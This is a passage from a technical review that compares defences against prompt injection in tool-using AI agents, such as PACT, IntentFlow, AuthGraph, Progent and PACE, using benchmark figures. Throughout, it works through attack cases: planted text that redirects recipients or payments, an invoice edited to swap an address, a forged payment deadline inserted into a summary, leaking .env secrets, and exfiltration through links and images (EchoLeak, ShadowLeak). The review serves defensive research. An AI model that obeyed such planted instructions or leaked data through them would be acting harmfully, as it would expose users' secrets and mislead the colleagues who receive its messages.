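Fan and colleagues first tested PACT against simplified reimplementations of FIDES and CaMeL, meant to compare the rules and not the full systems. They wrote 17 scenarios, nine harmless and eight with attacks, and gave every system the correct labels. PACT got all 17 right. The FIDES version blocked three harmless calls and missed five attacks, and the CaMeL version blocked six harmless calls and missed no attacks. In another 180 tests of the same kind, including attacks written after the contracts were final, PACT again made no mistakes.

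With correct labels and contracts, PACT was almost certain to pass the tests, because the team built the scenarios around the same difference between authority-bearing and content arguments that the monitor applies. The tests therefore can't show whether this rule suits real work, only that the software follows it.

The AgentDojo test is harder because PACT had to assign roles and labels automatically. It covered 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks on five models. The table gives utility under each defence and the number of attacks that succeeded with no defence.

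| Model | No defence | CaMeL | PACT | Successful attacks, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 20.6% | 11.3% | 18.6% | 2 of 27 |
| Qwen-plus | 60.8% | 29.9% | 45.4% | 3 of 27 |
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% | 1 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% | 1 of 27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% | 3 of 27 |

In the paper's main results table, neither CaMeL nor PACT let any attack through on any model. But the paper's text reports 96.3% security for PACT on Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus, meaning one of the 27 attacks succeeded. On the other three models, where the text and the table agree, PACT's task completion rate was 8 to 16 percentage points higher than CaMeL's.

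Only the utility figures are informative. So few attacks succeeded without a defence that PACT's security improvement comes from one to three cases per model. Even if none of the 27 attacks succeeded, the defence's true failure rate could still be about 12%, by the interval that Fan and colleagues use. On Qwen-max, PACT stopped one attack and completed eight fewer tasks than the undefended agent. Costa and colleagues had many more attack cases to measure, because they paired every injection with every user task in the same environment.

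In the same table, FIDES let through between one and four attacks, never fewer than the undefended model. This is hard to reconcile with Costa and colleagues' own result, in which no attack broke the policy. The two teams probably ran FIDES with different policies or settings, so this comparison is weak evidence about FIDES.

Two ablations, tests that remove one part of a system at a time, make a better case for PACT's design. In the first, Fan and colleagues replaced the roles with one threshold for all arguments on AgentDojo:

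| Version | Utility | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Every argument must come from the user | 14.4% | 100.0% |
| Every argument may be external | 18.6% | 92.6% |
| Requirement depends on the role | 18.6% | 96.3% |

The proof predicts this pattern, although the last two rows again differ in security by a single attack. The second ablation used controlled scenarios with correct labels. Without roles, utility fell from 100% to 40% and security stayed at 100%. When PACT did not keep the sources from earlier steps, utility was unaffected but security fell to 80%.

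Fan and colleagues also report a week of use with 280 calls across 15 tools, in which PACT blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 harmless calls. On InjecAgent, a larger set of attacks, both PACT and CaMeL blocked all 1,598 attack calls. The InjecAgent figures include no harmless calls, so a monitor that blocked everything would have done equally well.

The lost utility has two likely causes. The team attributes wrongly blocked calls mainly to errors in assigning roles. On 20 real tools, the automatic step got 87% of roles and 77% of sources right. The rule that a target must come from the user would also block some legitimate tasks even if all the labels were correct, such as paying a bill when the account number is only in the file.

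*NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written company policies into checks on tool calls, uses a looser requirement for payments. The agent may pay an account that the user named or that appears in the transaction history. In four AgentDojo tasks where the user's request didn't include the account number, this rule stopped all 37 attempts to pay the attacker. Rules derived from the request alone had no account number to compare against, so they let the attacker's account through. Under PACT's defaults, an account number taken from the transaction history would rank below "user" and fail.

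### Whether earlier systems decided per call

Fan and colleagues write that PACT differs from other systems by enforcing policy on each argument. They say FIDES and CaMeL both enforce policy on the tool call as a whole, and that such a policy can't let the message body depend on a web page while still requiring the recipient to come from the user.

This is wrong about what FIDES can express, though it is closer to the truth about what Costa and colleagues tested. Their paper, which appeared about a year before PACT, includes the `send_message` rule, which requires a trusted recipient but doesn't restrict the message. For most consequential tools, the policy they tested checked only the label on the choice of tool and ignored the labels on the arguments. For email and messages, it also checked the recipients, but only to protect secrecy.

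In a worked example in the FIDES paper, the user asks the agent to add Alice to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. The channel names are untrusted, so the planner hides them from the model, which passes the chosen one as a variable. This policy allows the call because the model never read an untrusted name, even though the channel determines where Alice gets access. Under the same policy, an agent could pay an account number that the quarantined model had copied from an untrusted bill. FIDES had labels that could have stopped this, but the tested policy didn't use them.

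CaMeL's design allows a separate requirement for each argument, since its `update_password` policy tests one argument by name. However, *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a proposal for using the system in companies, says that by default CaMeL rejects any call whose arguments contain untrusted data, and Fan and colleagues treat it the same way. The two descriptions may be compatible if the strict default applies only to tools without a policy.

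A system can also keep separate labels and then combine them. *SPIDES* (2026) applies policies modelled on those of FIDES to agents that use a web browser. Its test for consequential actions fails if any input to the tool is untrusted, including a value passed through a variable that the agent never read. The summary email would fail this test because its body is untrusted.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) appeared two months before PACT and also records where each argument came from. It builds a graph of the user's request and all the tool calls, with an arrow from each one to any later call that used a value from it as an argument. It treats unidentified sources as hostile, and a value that has passed through two or more untrusted retrievals in a row as a sign of a disguised injection. Wang and colleagues' survey cites it for tracing the values in sensitive arguments, but Fan and colleagues group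 it with systems that mainly judge whole calls or whole runs.

PACT's contribution is therefore narrower than the paper suggests. Earlier systems could already put separate conditions on separate arguments, but a developer had to write them for each tool. PACT provides a short list of roles with default requirements, so software can draft a contract from the tool's description. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that provenance tracking is not new and say PACT differs by checking the source of each argument's value against that argument's role.

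### Tests by other teams

*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) compares several defences with its own, which checks each value against the user's request. One of them, a simple imitation of argument-level provenance contracts, let through 144 of 200 attacks on the paper's own benchmark and 15 of 20 on tasks adapted from AgentDojo. Another, an imitation of CaMeL, let through 74 of the 200 and none of the 20.

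Only 32 of the 200 attacks targeted content arguments, where PACT would deliberately allow outside text, so the imitation must have missed many attacks on other arguments. Ameur and colleagues use these imitations to diagnose weaknesses and don't claim to rank the systems. FIDES also did much worse in PACT's tests than in the results its own developers reported. In both papers, the rival's system was tested in a version that its developers hadn't built, so neither comparison is a good guide to which design is safer.

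Argument-level checks also depend on how a tool divides its inputs. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL and Progent to agents that work through a command line. Progent checks calls against rules about tools and their arguments. On five models, with 200 pairs of attack and task for each, nine of the ten comparisons showed no clear difference from having no defence. The paper limits this finding to its own adaptations. But a command-line tool typically takes the whole command as one argument, so a command that sends an email contains the address and the text in the same string. The application would have to parse the string before it could require more trust of the address than of the text.

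## The case for checking each value against the user's request

An argument-level check can pass a recipient that the user never asked for. Suppose a user tells an agent, "Send the Q3 summary to my manager", and the agent searches the company directory and picks legal-team@company.com instead of manager@company.com. A provenance check passes the address because the directory is a trusted source and nobody has planted anything in it. Ameur and colleagues call such an address trusted-but-unauthorized. Such values can come from an out-of-date directory, an old email thread, or a document that an insider has planted.

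Stricter labels don't distinguish the manager's address from the legal team's, so the application has to determine whom the user meant. PACT by default requires a recipient to come from the user, but the user typed only "my manager", so both addresses would get the label "tool output" and fail. If the developer lowers the required trust until the manager's address passes, the legal team's address passes too.

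### IntentFlow's two conditions

IntentFlow, the system that Ameur and colleagues propose, sits between the model and its tools and compares each proposed value with a record of what the user asked for. This record, the intent contract, lists the action, the values the user authorized and the arguments that need protection. A language model (GPT-4o-mini) writes it from the user's request, and ordinary code then puts dates and lists into a standard form. For the Q3 summary, the contract might look like this:

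```json
{
  "action": "send_email",
  "recipient": "manager@company.com",
  "protected": ["recipient", "attachment"]
}
```

Because the request doesn't contain the address, IntentFlow looks it up in an alias directory, a table that maps phrases such as "my manager" to addresses. The prototype's table has 15 entries with 77 aliases, and a similar registry covers 11 endpoints, the network addresses of services the agent can query. People have to maintain both by hand. If the table still lists last year's manager, IntentFlow authorizes that person's address and blocks the current manager's.

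When the model proposes a call, IntentFlow traces each value to its source by text matching and applies two conditions. An argument a with value v is safe, under an intent contract I and a provenance policy P, if

IntentAuthorizes(v, a, I) ∧ ProvenanceAllowed(v, role(a), P).

| Proposed recipient | Source | Did the user authorize it? | Is the source allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| manager@company.com | directory | yes | yes |
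| legal-team@company.com | directory | no | yes |
| attacker@evil.io | planted text on a web page | no | no |

Content arguments get a looser rule and may take values from documents. Each argument receives one of four results, and the call gets the most restrictive of them:

- *Allow*: the application runs the call as proposed.
- *Sanitize*: IntentFlow rewrites a content value, and the application runs the changed call.
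- *Confirm*: the user decides.
- *Block*: the application doesn't run the call.

If IntentFlow can't resolve a phrase to an address, its hardened configuration blocks the call and another configuration asks the user.

The prototype applies the first condition loosely. For most authority-bearing arguments, it accepts any value that appears word for word in the request, whatever the user said about it. If a user asks for a summary of budget.xlsx in a new file, the agent could overwrite budget.xlsx, because the request contains that path. The request "send it to my manager, not to legal-team@company.com" would also authorize sending it to the legal team.

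### How IntentFlow performed

The main benchmark has 200 attacks on four tools (for email, calendar events, files and database queries), each paired with a harmless version of the same task. The number of successful attacks was 101 (50.5%) with a check on provenance alone and 24 (12.0%) with the hardened configuration of IntentFlow. Both let all 200 harmless tasks run and completed 46 of another 50 legitimate tasks that Ameur and colleagues had made harder.

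They also tested a check that only compares recipients, participants, paths and endpoints with the contract:

| Argument under attack | Attacks | Succeeded against the contract check alone | Succeeded against IntentFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients, participants, paths, endpoints | 126 | 0 | 0 |
| Attachments | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Database queries | 34 | 34 | 0 |
| Content, including event dates | 32 | 32 | 24 |

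IntentFlow stopped the attacks on queries by analysing the queries' syntax. Provenance can account for at most 16 of its blocks, those on attachments and dates. If the application already has the exact recipient the user wants to reach, checking where the address came from adds little.

However, the benchmark supplied this information in these tests. Its contracts were correct by construction (an oracle), and it also gave IntentFlow the role of each argument and identified which documents contained injections. A real application would have to work all of this out and would make some errors. Ameur and colleagues expect that wrong contracts would make provenance matter more, but they haven't measured this. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the contracts for all 400 tasks, no decision changed. They conclude that the benchmark, which a program generated from templates, doesn't test contract writing hard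 enough.

A second set has 50 attacks in which the wrong value comes from trusted internal material. All 50 succeeded against the provenance check and none against IntentFlow, which also ran all 50 legitimate tasks. Both attack results were nearly certain in advance, because a check on sources can't block anything when every source is trusted, and the correct contracts rule out almost all of the wrong values. The set shows the gap in provenance checks, but it doesn't measure how often an agent picks the wrong colleague when nobody is attacking it.

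An imitation of CaMeL also blocked all 50 attacks in this set, but it rejected 16 of the 50 legitimate tasks because it required every value to appear word for word in the request. Three of the rejected tasks used an alias for a person, and the other 13 used an alias for an endpoint. CaMeL itself has no such rule, so the result shows a drawback of exact matching and is little evidence about CaMeL.

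Alias tables avoid that problem only when their entries are correct. IntentFlow rejected five of 20 legitimate tasks adapted from AgentDojo because its registry gave a different address from the one in the task. In another test, it ran only 14 of 30 legitimate requests to endpoints. Asking the user raised this to 28, but the simulated user always answered correctly. The version that asks the user also sent 40 of the 50 trusted-but-unauthorized calls to that user, and all 40 counted as blocked. If a real user glanced at legal-team@company.com, recognized the company's name and clicked "yes", the unauthorized call would go through.

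IntentFlow has a clearer advantage when the labels are wrong. In 40 attacks, a document labeled as trusted contained a pasted block of outside text. The provenance check let all 40 through, while the hardened IntentFlow let none through.

No model chose the calls in these tests, but Ameur and colleagues also ran a live test in which GPT-4o-mini read the planted material and wrote its own calls. In 110 attacks, it proposed a corrupted call 17 times, and IntentFlow stopped all 17. Sixteen of the 17 came from one style of attack, which put the instruction and the attacker's value in separate documents. IntentFlow let 48 of 50 legitimate emails through. With only 17 corrupted calls to test, the true share that IntentFlow stops could be as low as 82%. The benchmark again supplied the contracts and injection labels.

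### AuthGraph: authorizing the source

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, also start from the user's request, but their system, AuthGraph, derives a permitted source for each argument instead of a permitted value. A planning model sees only the request and the list of tools, so planted text can't reach it. It writes down the expected tool calls and, for each sensitive argument, one of four permitted sources:

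- the user's request,
- the exact text of a named tool's results,
- the agent's own reasoning about those results, such as a summary,
- any source.

A second model records what the agent actually did, and a checker compares the two.

In one example, a user asks the agent to book a flight and a hotel for a conference. An attacker has planted the flight code EVIL-123 in a hotel listing. The plan allows the flight code to come only from the flight search, so the checker looks for EVIL-123 in those results, doesn't find it and reports an attack. A two-level trust label wouldn't help, because both searches return outside text.

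With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, AuthGraph reduced the share of successful attacks from 40% to 1%, while the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 79% to 76%. When AuthGraph ran without its check on argument sources, 18% of attacks succeeded.

The check is less strict than the example suggests. If a value isn't in the permitted results, the checker passes it to a language model. Under the prompt in the paper's appendix, this model must accept the value unless it can quote a planted instruction from the permitted results. Taken literally, this rule would let EVIL-123 through, because the planted text is in the hotel results, which aren't among the permitted ones.

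For the Q3 summary, the planning model would probably name the directory search as the source of the recipient. If the agent searched for "manager" and got one entry, the legal team's address would not be in the results. If it fetched the whole directory, both addresses would be in the results and pass the check. Ameur and colleagues make this objection but didn't run AuthGraph, and they note that its plans might exclude such a source. IntentFlow would reject the legal team's address in either case if its alias table was right.

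### Progent: a list of allowed calls

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) uses a language model to turn the user's request into a list of allowed calls before the agent reads anything. A rule can fix an argument's value, for example by allowing Slack messages only to `alice` while leaving the body unrestricted. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

The agent often learns the right value only while it works, so Progent lets the model propose new rules after a tool call. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current rules P allow, Progent applies new rules P′ automatically only if

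A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that they allow nothing new. A solver, a program that decides logical questions of this kind, makes the comparison. Any other change needs approval. On AgentDojo, only 6% of the updates did.

Most of the protection came from the initial rules, which alone reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5% with GPT-4o. Updates brought this down to 1.0%, even when Progent approved every request for more permissions, and careful human review brought it to zero. A model that has seen only the request can therefore anticipate much of what the agent will need, at least on AgentDojo. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark with more open-ended tasks. The agent completed 7% of its tasks with Progent, 51% with AuthGraph and 53% with no defence. They ran Progent themselves, so its developers might have got better results.

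Progent's guarantee also doesn't ensure that a message goes to the right recipient. In the paper's main example, the rules first allow Slack messages to anyone, then narrow to `alice` after the agent looks up the user's Slack name. Narrowing from anyone to an attacker's account would satisfy the same formula. The model that proposes the update has read the tool result, so text planted there could lead it to propose the wrong name, and Progent would apply the change without asking.

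For the Q3 summary, the request doesn't contain the manager's address, so the first rules can't either. They might allow email to anyone and narrow after the directory search, but if the model then picks the wrong address, the narrowed rules will allow it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request can produce rules that allow too much.

### PACE: permissions that only the request can create

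*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary code to turn the user's authenticated request into permissions that limit the purpose, resources, arguments and budget of later calls. Nothing the agent reads can change these permissions, and the model can't create or widen one through anything it writes. Before a tool runs, PACE lists the effects the call would have and checks that a permission covers each of them. A separate provenance check looks for a recorded path from untrusted or secret data to an unsafe effect. If it finds one, it proposes an action that would break the path, usually blocking the call.

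The team switched these checks on and off in 1,167 cases from several benchmarks, using the Qwen-3.8-27B model. For two of the benchmarks, the results were:

| Version | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Provenance check only | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
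| Permission check only | 0.0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Full PACE | 0.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 33.3% |

The provenance check alone stops the attacks by blocking almost everything, much as a whole-call check does. The permission check stops nearly as many attacks and leaves most of the AgentDojo tasks working. This agrees with the IntentFlow results, where the contract also provided most of the protection for recipients. Here the permissions came from the request rather than from an answer key. However, the team wrote separate policies for each benchmark, and a general-purpose assistant would not have such policies.

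The tested version lets the permission check restore calls that the provenance check has blocked, so that tasks can still be completed. The paper's full formal guarantee covers a stricter version that the team didn't test. The tested version reduced task completion by at most about three percentage points on the complete benchmarks, but halved it on the AgentDyn cases in the table.

PACE's tests also show that newer models still need such checks. The most effective group of AgentDojo attacks succeeded every time against gpt-5.6-luna with no defence, and 8.1% of the time with PACE.

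### When an untrusted source has to supply the recipient

Sometimes the user wants the agent to take a recipient's address from outside text. "Reply to the address given on the invoice" is an ordinary request, but the address isn't in the request and probably isn't in any alias table. It comes from an emailed document with the lowest trust label. Suppose the invoice gives billing@supplier.com, and an attacker has added an instruction to use accounts@evil.com instead.

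IntentFlow's hardened configuration blocks both addresses because neither is in the contract or the request. The version that asks the user blocks both if it has marked the invoice as containing an injection. Otherwise, it asks the user to approve either address. The attack fails unless the user approves it, but the agent can never send the reply by itself.

AuthGraph can let an agent send a message to an attacker's address if that address is on the invoice. The planning model, which sees the request but not the invoice, can name the tool that reads the invoice as the permitted source of the recipient. An address from some other web page should then fail the check, but accounts@evil.com passes just as billing@supplier.com does, because both are on the invoice.

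Wang and colleagues discuss almost the same case. A user asks the agent to invite Alice to a code repository and says her details are in a particular folder. An attacker has planted an instruction in the file there to invite trustme@gmail.com instead. The normal and hijacked runs use the same tools and take the address from the same source, so AuthGraph can't distinguish them. Wang and colleagues argue that no authorization rule has been broken, because the user chose to trust the file. They add that requiring the address to come from the user would break the task for anyone who doesn't know Alice's address. They found two such failures in 60 AgentDyn samples and left them out of their reported results.

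Their second argument is stronger than their first. The user trusted the file to give Alice's address, not to choose a different guest. This kind of request isn't rare, since they estimate that about 40% of AgentDyn tasks tell the agent to rely on something it will read.

Progent's response to the invoice depends on its initial rules. If they allow no email, or only email to named people, adding the invoice's address requires approval. If they allow email to anyone, a model that has read the invoice can narrow the rule to accounts@evil.com without approval. PACE would have to block the reply unless the permission itself specified taking the address from the invoice. Such a permission would seem to have AuthGraph's weakness, unless it also specified which address on the invoice to use.

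*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes a finer distinction, between text that fills in a detail of what the user authorized and text that would authorize something more. Its system, SARA, uses an isolated model to find passages in tool results that call for an action, and records which values those passages introduced. Such a value can't gain authority by reappearing later in the run. SARA could therefore treat a plain line with the supplier's address differently from "send replies to accounts@evil.com instead", although both are on the invoice. On AgentDojo and AgentDyn, no more than 0.63% of attacks succeeded against SARA in any of the four main tests.

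An attacker can get around that distinction by replacing billing@supplier.com with accounts@evil.com in the invoice and adding no instruction. The invoice then contains one address, in the usual place, and the agent does what the user asked. To catch this, the application needs a second source for the supplier's address, much as NOMOS checks a payment against the transaction history. A new supplier has no history, so the user would have to confirm the address another way, such as by phoning the supplier.

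## How much trust the body of a message needs

Argument-level checks usually accept a message body from any source, because otherwise an agent couldn't email anyone a summary of a web page. But the person who gets that email reads it as a message from a colleague. Suppose the text planted in evil.com contains an instruction to keep the address the same and add a sentence to the summary, which warns that the company will lose its current price unless someone confirms the payment details this week. The email goes to boss@company.com, as the user asked. The recipient's label is correct, so PACT would allow the email, and so would FIDES under a policy that accepts an untrusted message.

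A body can also contain something its reader isn't allowed to know, or a link or image that passes information to someone else. Labels can do a lot to prevent leaks like these, but very little to prevent misleading text.

### Misleading text that reaches the right person

The 24 attacks that got past IntentFlow in its main test all changed content arguments, while none of the 134 on authority-bearing arguments succeeded. Ameur and colleagues break down the content attacks by field:

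| Field under attack | Attacks | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Email subjects | 8 | 8 |
| Event descriptions | 8 | 8 |
| File contents | 8 | 8 |
| Event dates | 8 | 0 |

IntentFlow can check an event's date against the one the user asked for, but it can't check a subject or a description this way because the user left the wording to the agent. None of the 32 attacks on content arguments changed the body of an email, but IntentFlow applies the same loose rule to bodies as to subjects, so attacks on bodies would probably have worked too.

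The overall success rate of 12% therefore depends on how many content attacks the benchmark contains. Two other versions of the benchmark also gave 12%, but only because the program that writes the tasks includes the same number of these attacks each time.

Ameur and colleagues also wrote 42 attacks designed around how IntentFlow works. Four succeeded, all from a group of eight that the paper calls role confusion. In those four, the attacker hid an address or an instruction in a subject, body, description or file, none of which IntentFlow inspects. An address in the body can't redirect the email, but the reader may write to it. If another agent handles the reader's mail, a hidden instruction could act as a prompt injection against that agent. The team strengthened IntentFlow with these attacks in mind, so new ones might succeed more often.

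PACT excludes such attacks from its guarantee. Fan and colleagues call it a defence for authority binding, "not a general content-safety filter". PACT limits what outside text may decide instead of trying to recognize malicious text, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording an injection if the labels and contracts are right. A filter that looks for harmful wording can't guarantee this. But PACT's approach can't protect the body, because the honest summary and the manipulated one both come from the user's instruction and the page, so they have the same label.

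The exclusion matters more in broader tests. On Agent-SafetyBench, which covers many kinds of unsafe agent behavior, PACT blocked 74.7% of the unsafe cases and completed 39.3% of the harmless tasks. Fan and colleagues say the cases it missed were mostly actions in a browser's interface and requests that only retrieve information, which a check on arguments can only partly cover.

Requiring a trusted body would block the legitimate summary too, but in some cases a stricter rule would block little useful work. If the user dictates the message, as with "Please come to the office", the application can require that exact text. A subject line is also easier to protect than a body. In FIDES, the main model can write "Summary of evil.com" as a trusted subject and pass the untrusted summary as the body.

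The user can also read the text before it goes out. Microsoft (2025) describes this approach in an account of its defences against prompt injection: Copilot in Outlook drafts an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it. Microsoft accepts that this makes the product less convenient. A draft gives the user something more concrete to judge than a pop-up about an untrusted context. But a user who asked for a summary to avoid reading the page may not notice a false sentence in the summary.

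### Protecting the agent's judgment

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* that a secure agent must also reach its conclusions without being swayed by manipulation. They call this judgment integrity. The other three properties they say an agent needs are that its actions trace back to the user's instructions, that data goes only where it is allowed, and that tools do only what they are described as doing.

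One example is an agent that reviews scientific papers. An author adds a sentence to a paper claiming that leading experts consider it the best in its field. The agent has to read the paper to review it, and it gives the paper a higher score because of the added sentence. The sentence isn't an instruction, and the agent makes no forbidden tool call.

To define the property, they write q for the user's request, d for the data the agent has to read and J(q, d) for its decision, such as a score or a ranking. An attacker adds some text δ that wouldn't change the answer of a correct reasoner. Judgment integrity requires that, for every such δ,

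J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d),

where d ⊕ δ is the data with the text added. The review agent violates this if the praise raises its score, because praise doesn't change what the paper contributes.

The condition fits a score or a yes-or-no decision better than a summary, which can have many correct wordings. It also depends on what counts as a correct answer. If evil.com contains a hidden note telling the agent to invent a payment deadline, a correct summary would leave the deadline out, so including it violates the condition. If a false deadline is displayed openly on the page, a correct summary would report it. An agent with perfect judgment integrity would therefore still send the boss the false deadline, ideally attributed to the page.

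An application can't check the condition during a run, because it has only the altered page and doesn't know which part the attacker added. Qu and colleagues consider judgment the hardest of the properties to protect. An application can separate the choice of tool or recipient from untrusted data, but it can't keep the data away from a judgment that depends on it. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that current systems can't fully meet their standard and offer it as a target, much as formal verification sets a standard that few large programs can meet.

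In a comparison of 11 defences against the four properties, none fully provided judgment integrity. Five got a partial rating, mostly because they try to detect or remove suspicious text. CaMeL got the full rating for following the user's instructions and for controlling data, but none for judgment integrity, because a misleading passage can distort an assessment without causing a forbidden call. The ratings are based on the defences' designs, not on new attack tests. They suggest that a developer who wants to protect the body should add a detector to the argument-level check, even though the detector will miss some attacks. Fan and colleagues likewise describe PACT as complementary to defences that examine content.

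### Who may read the body

Sometimes a message to the right recipient contains true information that the recipient shouldn't see. In another example from Qu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to debug an application and email a report to a teammate. An instruction planted in a log file makes the agent add secrets from the `.env` file to the report. A check on the recipient doesn't catch this, because the user chose the teammate.

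To catch this, the application needs a confidentiality label on the body. A simple label marks data as public or secret, which isn't enough when colleagues are allowed to see different data. Costa and colleagues also describe labels that list the people who may read each piece of data. When the agent combines several pieces, only the people on every list may read the result.

If S₁ to Sₙ are the reader lists of everything that went into a message and R is the set of people who will receive it, the application may send the message only if

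R ⊆ S₁ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ,

so every recipient must be on every list. In the debugging example, the teammate may read the log but not `.env`. The report's reader list contains only the user, and the application doesn't send it.

Microsoft's post on information-flow control gives an example without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with the unanswered emails in his inbox. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. An agent that has read both emails might put the figures in its reply to Marco. The reply's reader list is

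{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

Marco isn't on the list, so the agent can't send him the reply without asking. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, its list would have been {Alex, Priya, Marco}. The reply's list would then be {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could send it.

The rule bases a reply's reader list on everything in the model's context, regardless of what the reply says. A reply that only thanks Marco for his message still has the reader list {Alex}, because the model had Priya's email in its context when it wrote the reply. The agent would also need approval to answer Priya, since it has read Marco's email and she isn't on that email's reader list. After the agent has read a few emails from different people, almost every reply would need approval.

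This is the confidentiality version of the problem with a single context label, and the same remedies apply. FIDES can keep each email in its own variable and have the quarantined model write a reply to Marco from his email alone. That reply would have the list {Alex, Marco}, so the application could send it. RTBAS could blank out Priya's email before the model writes to Marco, if its screener found the email irrelevant.

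### When the agent may share more widely

People often have good reasons to share information with someone who couldn't previously read it. Alex may want Marco to have the sales figures after all, but a strict reader check would stop the agent from sending them. Releasing information to people outside its reader list is called declassification. Planted text could make the agent do this for an attacker. Robust declassification lets the agent share more widely only when untrusted data couldn't have influenced the decision.

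Costa and colleagues' whole-call rule, which requires everything in a consequential call to be trusted, can be combined with the reader check for the strongest protection. Applying only the whole-call rule gives a form of robust declassification, in which the agent can send information to people outside the reader list, but only in a trusted context. Costa and colleagues think the application can assume that sharing in such a context is intentional.

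Microsoft provides a policy of this kind for `SendMessageToChannel`, a tool that posts messages in its workplace chat program, Teams:

1. If the context is trusted, the application posts the message.
2. If the context is untrusted, the policy looks up the channel's members and removes everyone on the message's reader list. If nobody is left, the application posts the message.
3. If anyone is left, the application asks the user and identifies the people who would gain access.

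The post's sample call contains a message that the company will announce a new model on Friday. The message's reader list has two people, and the context is untrusted. The agent can post the message without the user's approval in a channel with only those two members. If the channel has a third member, the user has to approve the message first. The approval request is more useful than a general warning about untrusted content because it shows the user who would learn something new.

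This policy is looser than the rule in the Marco example. If the application labels mail from colleagues as trusted, the context stays trusted after the agent has read both emails. The agent could then post Priya's figures in a channel that Marco belongs to, and the policy would allow the post without checking the channel's members. This could happen without anyone planting an instruction and without Alex deciding to share the figures.

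The policy assumes that a model acting on trusted data does what the user intends. But the same post warns developers that a model's mistake can cause anything a user's prompt could, and Costa and colleagues mention that models misread users' intentions even when all the data is trusted. Robust declassification protects against an attacker who wants to widen the audience. A developer who is also worried about mistakes would have to check the readers in every context, so users would get more approval requests, including for messages they had asked the agent to share.

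The policy checks the context label for trust and the message's own label only for who may read it. The sample call marks its text as trusted, but the policy would make the same decision if the text came from a stranger's web page. It therefore allows misleading text as long as every member may read the message.

### Links and images

The reader check assumes that only the recipients receive the message, which isn't always true if it contains links or images. When a reader clicks a link, their browser sends the link's address to a server. An image stored on a server rather than in the message can cause its address to be sent without a click, because the reader's browser or mail program fetches the image automatically. As Microsoft explains, a hijacked agent can put private data into either address, which reaches the attacker when the program requests it.

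PACT gives a web address the role of a target when the address is a separate argument, as in a page-fetching tool. In the body of an email, the same address is part of a content argument, which PACT allows by default to come from any source. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack in which a crafted email caused ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to open an address containing data from the user's inbox. Because the agent opened the address itself, a check on that argument could have stopped the request. If the agent had put the address in a message for someone else to open, the check would have needed to examine the message text.

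EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows that an agent can leak data without sending a message to anyone else. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is an account from the research team that found it. An outsider could send an employee an ordinary-looking email. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering one of the employee's questions, the email's text could cause Copilot to leak other information through links or images in its answer. The images loaded automatically, so the employee didn't have to click anything. The information at risk included the chat history and any company documents Copilot had fetched. The attack got past several existing protections.

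The flaw is listed in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public database of security vulnerabilities. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Microsoft fixed it and said it knew of no attacks on customers.

Copilot's answer would have passed checks on both recipients and reader lists, because it went to the employee, who was allowed to read everything in it. A policy that runs only before tool calls might not have examined the answer. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless by default, and suggest running the policy earlier in the loop when they aren't. Replies aren't harmless by default in any application that loads images or displays clickable links in them.

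In May 2026, Simon Willison, a software developer who collects reports of such attacks, described a similar problem. He wrote that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, and that these emails could contain external images, which could leak data when the user opened the message. A developer might well exempt the user's own address from approval because it looks like the safest possible recipient.

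One remedy is to treat a link as another recipient. Microsoft suggests modelling displayed links to unapproved hosts as public channels. R in the reader rule then includes everyone, so the application may send the message only if all the information in it is public. The application could still include such a link in a summary of evil.com, but not in a summary of the user's mailbox. Microsoft also blocks some images and links outright, which has the advantage of not relying on labels. Either method works only if the application finds every address that the reader's program might open.

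The secrecy rule doesn't protect the reader from the site a link leads to. The rule allows a link copied unchanged from evil.com, because the page is public and the link reveals almost nothing about the user. But the link may lead the boss to a fake login page. Microsoft warns that a hijacked agent could send links like this to the user's colleagues. Since the email comes from the user's real account, it would pass the standard checks for forged senders. Links therefore also need a trust check. For example, the application could accept only addresses that the user supplied or hosts that the company has approved. It could remove any other link and keep the surrounding text, so the boss would still get the summary.

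### Attachments

An attachment argument usually contains a file's name or location, which the application uses to attach the file. Whoever sets the argument decides which file leaves the user's computer. Ameur and colleagues therefore count attachments as authority-bearing, and PACT treats file paths as targets. If the user asks the agent to send the boss a summary with budget.xlsx attached, a web page shouldn't be able to replace that file with payroll.xlsx, even if the email still goes to the boss.

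A reader check might not stop this, because the boss may be allowed to read the payroll file. If the email went to a teammate, the reader check could catch a wrong file that the trust check had missed, such as one the agent picked from a trusted folder by mistake. Every recipient has to be on the file's reader list, regardless of who is allowed to read the body.

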